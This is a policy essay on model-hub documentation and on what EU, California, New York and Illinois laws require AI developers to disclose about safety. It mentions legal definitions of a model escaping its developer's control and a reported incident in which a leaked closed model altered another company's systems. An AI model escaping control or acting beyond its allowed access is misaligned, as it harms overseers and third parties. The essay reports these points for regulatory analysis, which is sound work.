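These problems are good reasons to require little and to ask for facts instead of descriptions. The hub could ask every uploader to name the parent model, say what they changed, and choose between "I tested this version" and "I have not tested this version". Someone who had run no tests could finish in a minute and would have no reason to invent anything. Anyone who chose the first option would add the name of the test, the result, and whether they had filters on. The hub could automatically attach the identifier of the uploaded files to each result, so that a result copied to a new version would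 not match it.

If an uploader described a model as "safe", "safer" or "aligned" on its card, the website could ask for a link to a test or a description of the method. Software would make mistakes, just as the keyword searches did. It might flag a card that described a data format as "safe", so the uploader should be able to dismiss the request. For models with many downloads, staff could check a random sample of the linked results each month and label the ones they managed to repeat.

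The hub could also help with restrictions on use. Hugging Face already lets developers require users to accept terms before downloading a model. This gives a use policy a stronger legal basis than a link at the bottom of a page, but only if the licence allows such restrictions.

If Hugging Face made safety fields compulsory, it might lose some uploaders to other hubs, particularly developers in China, where Alibaba runs a hub called ModelScope. A one-minute form is unlikely to drive many away, but requiring full safety evaluations probably would. Nvidia plans to buy Hugging Face and also publishes models there, so outsiders would have good reason to watch which fields Nvidia made compulsory and whether its own model cards passed the same checks.

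## What EU and US state laws require developers to publish

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require some AI developers to document their models. Unlike a hub's documentation rules, these laws still apply if a developer uploads to a different hub. People who read model cards will see little of this documentation, because most safety documents required by EU law go to regulators or to companies that build on the model, and the state laws require public reports only from developers of the very largest models.

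### How the laws measure a model

All four laws use the amount of computation that went into training to decide which models to cover. A common estimate for language models is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to run the model and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token.

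The EU has two thresholds. Above $10^{23}$ operations, the European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose", and above $10^{25}$ it presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. The three states share a threshold of $10^{26}$. Three invented models, all released with open weights, would fall under these laws as follows:

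| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wren | 32 billion | 15 trillion | $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ | EU general-purpose |
| Tern | 50 billion | 40 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | Both EU thresholds |
| Crane | 200 billion | 100 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | Both EU thresholds and the states' |

The formula is too rough to settle close cases. If Tern had 40 billion active parameters instead of 50 billion, its estimated total would be $9.6 \times 10^{24}$, just under the EU's upper threshold. Reinforcement learning after the main training run could then push the total over the threshold, because the EU counts cumulative computation. The states also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer.

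Outsiders often can't do the calculation. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 95 billion active parameters, but Alibaba has not disclosed how much text it trained the model on. The model would pass the EU's upper threshold of $10^{25}$ at about 17.5 trillion tokens and the states' threshold of $10^{26}$ at about 175 trillion. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so Qwen3.8 probably exceeds the EU threshold but not the states'.

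### Who sees the EU's documents

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering a model for download counts as placing it on the market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations is only a guide. It covers models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video, and a model with an unusually narrow range of abilities may fall outside the definition even if it passes the threshold. The Commission associates the threshold with models of about one billion parameters trained on large datasets, so many small language models from well-known companies qualify.

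The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the provisions as they stood on 27 July 2026. That text includes the EU's recent amendments to the Act, and it marks no changes to this article. Providers have four main duties:

| What the provider must prepare | Who receives it | Does it apply to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including how the provider tested the model and the results | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Only to those with systemic risk |
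| Information on what the model can and cannot do | Companies that plan to build it into their products | Only to those with systemic risk |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | No required recipient | Yes |
| A summary of the training content | The public | Yes |

Only the training summary has to be public. Readers can learn from it what sort of material a model was trained on, but not how often the model refuses harmful requests or what information about pathogens it contains. Test results go in the technical documentation, which authorities must keep confidential if they obtain it.

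According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, the rest of the technical documentation includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, architecture, number of parameters, and types of input and output. Developers of open models often publish these details in model cards anyway, so the Act keeps confidential the part of the file that readers of model cards most often lack.

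Companies that build on a model get more information than the public does, but perhaps not test results. The provider must give them documentation that allows "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though it can protect its trade secrets. The European Commission's list of what this documentation contains includes intended tasks, use policies, technical specifications, integration requirements and information about the data, but not safety scores. A company building a homework helper could argue that a tendency to give violent answers is a limitation it needs to know about, but the provider might satisfy the duty with a general warning.

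### The exemption for open-source models

Wren's developer is exempt from both documentation duties if the release meets the Act's conditions for free and open-source models. The licence must let people access, use, change and distribute the model, and the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and how to use it. The European Commission adds that the developer must not charge for the model. A developer outside the EU that meets these conditions also does not have to appoint an EU representative.

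The Commission's reasons are that open models support research and innovation and that their openness already makes them transparent. The second reason is only partly right. Outsiders can test Wren using its published weights, but they can't learn from the weights which tests the developer ran, what it found or which results it left out. To get that information they have to repeat the work, and few people have the expertise to do that for biological weapons risks.

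The exemption may also discourage developers from restricting harmful uses. A permissive licence such as MIT clearly allows all the required freedoms, but a custom licence with a long list of forbidden uses may not, so a developer who writes enforceable restrictions could lose the exemption.

Tern's developer cannot use the exemption, because it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the $10^{25}$ threshold, or of learning that the model will pass it. In the notice, the developer can argue that Tern is less capable than the most advanced models or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

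As long as Tern is classified as posing systemic risk, its developer must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and misuse. For an open model, protection against theft matters only before release, because anyone can download the weights afterwards. The Commission's summary of these duties does not mention testing the model with modified weights. But the developer must assess risks from the model's use, and it could hardly do that thoroughly for open weights without considering fine-tuning.

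If Qwen3.8 does exceed $10^{25}$ operations, Alibaba must give the EU a risk assessment and a technical file with test results, but it could do so without adding a safety score to its public model card.

### People who modify a model

Almost nobody who fine-tunes an open model becomes a provider under the AI Act. The European Commission interprets the Act as making someone a provider only if their modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. Even then, that person has to document only the changes and the new training data.

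If a cooking website fine-tunes Wren on 20,000 recipe conversations of 1,000 tokens each, the training takes about $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations by the formula. A third of Wren's training compute is $9.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or 250,000 times as much. The website would have to train Wren on about five trillion tokens to reach that amount.

The rule spares the website an unreasonable amount of paperwork, but computation is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. Someone can remove most of a model's refusals with very little training, and can merge two models with none. The person who uploads an "uncensored" copy of Wren therefore has no duty as a provider to document what they did. The Commission will base its enforcement on this reading, although it is not binding and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree.

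### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

The Code's transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form that covers the information for authorities and for companies building on the model, and marks who should receive each item. Signatories keep the form up to date and give authorities the items marked for them on request. The Code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information, but does not require publication.

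The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A signatory sends the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the risk assessment, the safeguards and why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. This report is the closest EU equivalent to the reasoning OpenAI published for gpt-oss. Signatories promise to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive material. If Tern's developer signed, regulators might receive a detailed account of what a fine-tuned copy could do, while the public might receive a one-paragraph summary or nothing.

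Secrecy makes sense for hazardous details, and a developer may be more candid in a confidential report. But the Code also largely lets signatories decide whether to publish harmless details such as the scores and the expert baseline.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Meta, which had released many open-weight models, declined to sign in July 2025. Providers that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

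### What the Commission can do

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. During that first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out all their promises. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand documents and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The €15 million limit applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €40 million could in theory have to pay more than a third of it.

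The Commission can fine a developer for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request, or for refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). Suppose Tern's developer writes on the hub that the model "cannot help with biological weapons", although its own tests found that it could. The developer would risk a fine for misleading information only if it repeated the claim in a formal reply, because the hub statement doesn't answer a Commission request. It would also risk a fine if it had neglected its separate duty to assess the risk.

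The Act also lets the Commission order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, the Commission would need to use this power before release or very soon afterwards to have much effect on who can run the model.

### California's release reports

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before.

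AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law's text. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or intends to train, a general model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The developer must use that much computation themselves, so someone who downloads Crane and briefly fine-tunes it does not become a frontier developer. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. To "deploy" a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment.

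Every frontier developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new model. The report must include the developer's website and contact details, the model's release date, languages, output types and intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A model card with these details is enough. None of them is a safety result, and a good model card from a hobbyist might already include most of them.

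Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps they took under their safety framework. They must also publish the framework and follow it. They are therefore legally required to have the kind of policy that DeepSeek adopted voluntarily.

A summary can still contain little detail, because the statute doesn't require the number of questions, the settings or the scores of altered copies. Crane's developer might write, "We tested for biological risk and found it acceptable. No outside evaluators took part." A regulator could object that this hardly summarises the results. Developers may also remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and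 keep the original for five years.

#### Which risks count

A catastrophic risk in SB 53 is one that could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- Given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision.
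- Escaped the control of its developer or user.

This leaves out most of what people mean by model safety. Developers do not have to report on bias, bad medical advice, sexual images of children or the manipulation of voters. The cyberattack condition also appears to exclude a model that helps with an attack directed by a person. Concordia AI found roughly this behavior in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The definition also affects the argument from added risk. It excludes information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. Crane's developer could therefore leave out a recipe that appears in textbooks, but not one that appears only in rival open models' answers. The developer could still argue that Crane would not "materially contribute" to an attack if an equally capable model were available. A court might accept that argument, but the exclusion does not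 make it an automatic defence.

#### False statements about risk

SB 53 has the most direct rule on safety claims of these laws. It prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. The rule covers statements outside the required reports, so it should apply to a model card, a blog post or an interview. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

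Suppose Crane's card says that the model "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon". If the developer had fine-tuned a copy that outscored experts on the relevant tests, the claim would probably be misleading, even if the released version refused every question. If the developer had run no tests, it might sincerely believe the claim but would struggle to show that such confidence was reasonable. A narrower claim, such as "the released version refused 396 of our 400 biology questions, and we did not test altered versions", would be much easier to defend.

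Vaguer claims are harder to challenge. "Crane is our safest model yet" might refer to insults, medical advice or weapons, and only a statement about weapons would clearly concern catastrophic risk. The rule may therefore encourage developers to be vague, or to say nothing beyond what the law requires.

SB 53's penalties are also limited. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. If Crane's developer had revenue of $80 million, it would break the law by making a false statement but would not face that penalty. SB 53 does not replace other legal duties, so general laws against deceptive business practices might still apply.

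Proving that a developer's statement is false usually requires knowing what the developer found internally. SB 53 makes this easier by protecting employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the attorney general. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these are exempt from public records requests.

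### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) page. Lawmakers replaced the original 2025 text with one close to California's law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same thresholds, release reports and rule on false statements as California's law. It requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each part of their frameworks, while California requires only a description. A first violation can cost a large developer $1 million, and each later one $3 million.

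The biggest difference for documentation may come later, from an office New York is setting up within its Department of Financial Services. The office can write rules and consider further publication requirements, so it could ask for, say, the scores behind a summary. Large developers must also file a statement with the office, but this covers ownership and contact details rather than safety.

The RAISE Act does not apply to academic research at accredited colleges and universities in New York. It also does not treat companies that only host, license or build on other people's models as frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hosting the model therefore does not make Hugging Face responsible for Crane's report.

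Illinois passed its own version, Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require independent audits. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Concordia AI described similar conditions for its work on V4 Pro, but Illinois makes them legal requirements.

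The auditor checks whether the company followed the law, not whether the model is safe, but the audit could still expose a misleading claim. It covers the whole section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that contains the rule on false statements and the requirements for the framework and release reports. The auditor also gets access to unredacted versions of the published documents. An auditor who found that Crane's card contradicted the developer's test records would have good reason to report the contradiction as a material deviation.

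The developer must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report covers how the auditor worked, who took part and whether the company substantially complied, but it does not have to include test scores.

Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, to make their claims easier to verify. Researchers could collect these summaries automatically, without the unreliable keyword searches they have used on model cards, but the format would not make a statement that the risk was acceptable any easier to check.

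Lawyers have disagreed about when release reports become mandatory in Illinois. Wilson Sonsini expects most of the law to apply from January 2027, with only the framework and audit duties starting in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, puts the reports in 2028 as well. The statute's text supports the earlier date, since 2028 appears in the provisions on frameworks and audits but not in the one on release reports. The difference should matter little to a developer that already publishes a report for California.

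Developers cannot avoid these laws by moving abroad or to another state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that they apply to any developer whose frontier models are accessible to users in the three states. However, enforcing a $1 million penalty against a company with no American office could be difficult, and a state could not remove the weights from computers overseas.

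### The federal review

The US government also runs a voluntary safety review for advanced models, which apparently excludes open-weight ones. The evidence for this is thin, as it comes from an opinion article, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), which describes the programme as secretive. The article attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign against possible restrictions on Chinese open models, led by Nvidia and a group called the Little Tech Association.

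The exclusion would treat two versions of one company's model very differently. Meta disclosed in August that a testing firm's mistake had let its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 onto the internet during a security test, and that the model had altered another company's systems. Meta planned to release the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy argues that publishing the weights does not justify giving version 1.2 less scrutiny than version 1.1.

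Opponents of including open models in a review argue that it would be pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that fine-tuning can also weaken closed models' safeguards. This is true, but a company that hosts fine-tuning can watch for abuse and close accounts. A better answer is that reviewers can remove the safeguards themselves and test the resulting model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

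MacCarthy wants the government to be able to ban an open model that fails. He argues that a ban would work reasonably well because most people get models through hubs and run them on large cloud services. A ban would make a dangerous model less convenient to use, but it would not stop a determined attacker who already had the file or could get it abroad. MacCarthy accepts that foreign companies and servers are the main obstacle and calls for cooperation with China.

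Even if the review excludes open models, the government can still test them, as CAISI has done. But developers of open models apparently have no regular federal review to go through before release.

### What each developer would have to publish

For Wren, Tern and Crane, the laws require the following to be public, assuming that Wren qualifies for the EU's open-source exemption:

| Law | Wren | Tern | Crane |
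|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training summary | Training summary | Training summary |
| EU Code of Practice, if the developer signed | Nothing on safety | Summary of the safety report, where necessary | Summary of the safety report, where necessary |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Nothing | Nothing | Basic release report; with revenue above $500 million, also a safety framework and risk summaries |
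| Illinois | Nothing | Nothing | Basic release report; with revenue above $500 million, also risk summaries and, from 2028, a framework and a redacted audit |

Tern's developer must do much more than Wren's, but nearly all the additional work is for regulators and business customers, so someone comparing the two models on a hub might see no difference in their safety documentation.

The state laws use a developer's revenue to decide whether Crane's card has to include anything about danger, while the EU duties don't depend on revenue. A start-up could spend several hundred million dollars of investors' money on Crane, earn $80 million from customers and publish only the basic report. An established company with revenue above the threshold would have to publish its risk findings for the same model. Revenue is used as a measure of whether a company can pay for assessments, but it is a poor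 one in an industry where young companies raise large sums before they sell much.

### Whether smaller models should be exempt

Very few models on Hugging Face come near the upper thresholds. Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models exceed $10^{26}$ operations today and cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Even if all 200 were on Hugging Face now, they would be about one in 16,000 of the models there. The $10^{25}$ threshold covers more models, but the European Commission estimated in 2025 that training one costs tens of millions, which rules out hobbyists and most universities. The lower EU threshold covers many companies' models, but the duties that remain for open-source releases concern copyright and training data. For most derivatives, developers have no obligations under any of these rules.

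Chae and colleagues point out that EU and California duties to disclose safety risks apply mainly to models above the upper thresholds. For other models, documentation depends on the developer's habits and the hub's mostly optional template.

There is a good case for exempting smaller developers. California's legislature wanted warning of serious risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. A student who had to run a biological weapons evaluation before sharing a compressed model would probably not share it. Regulators would also struggle to read safety reports on the thousands of repositories that people create every day, and would learn more from a few good reports on the models most likely to be dangerous.

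Computation is a convenient way to choose those models because developers can estimate it before they start training. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would require small developers to run the tests that the law is meant to spare them. Computation has also been a reasonable guide to ability, since larger models trained on more data have generally known more and reasoned better.

That guide becomes less reliable as training methods improve. If developers could reach the same ability with half the computation each year, a model as capable as Crane would take about $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train after three years, which is far below the states' threshold and not much above the EU's. Distilling a large model into a small one has a similar effect.

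Lawmakers foresaw part of this problem. EU law requires the Commission to adjust its threshold when technology changes. California requires a yearly review of its definitions from 2027, and its legislature acknowledged in the law (text from AGORA) that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks. But these updates take time, and an open model released before an update remains available afterwards.

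A lower threshold would not address harms that need little computation, such as using altered image models to make synthetic child sexual abuse material. The states' thresholds are far too high to cover small image models, and their definition of catastrophic risk does not include this harm. Other laws forbid the images, but none of the documentation rules described here would require a small developer to report how easily its model produces them.

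Most uploaders could not manage a legal duty to run tests, but they could comply with a ban on false safety claims. Lawmakers could reserve full risk assessments for the largest or most capable models and extend California's rule on misleading statements to everyone who publishes a model, with penalties that depend on the publisher's means. The extended rule would need to cover ordinary safety claims as well as claims about catastrophic risk. An uploader who had run no tests could comply by saying so, and one who copied a score from the parent model's card would have to say whose result it was.

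Some small developers would respond by removing every mention of safety from their model cards. Readers would lose little without unsupported assurances, but they could be worse off without honest warnings. The rule should therefore apply to claims that a model is safe and leave developers free to warn of problems they have not measured. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith would also protect a student who ran a simple test, reported it accurately and later learned that the judge had mislabelled some of the answers.
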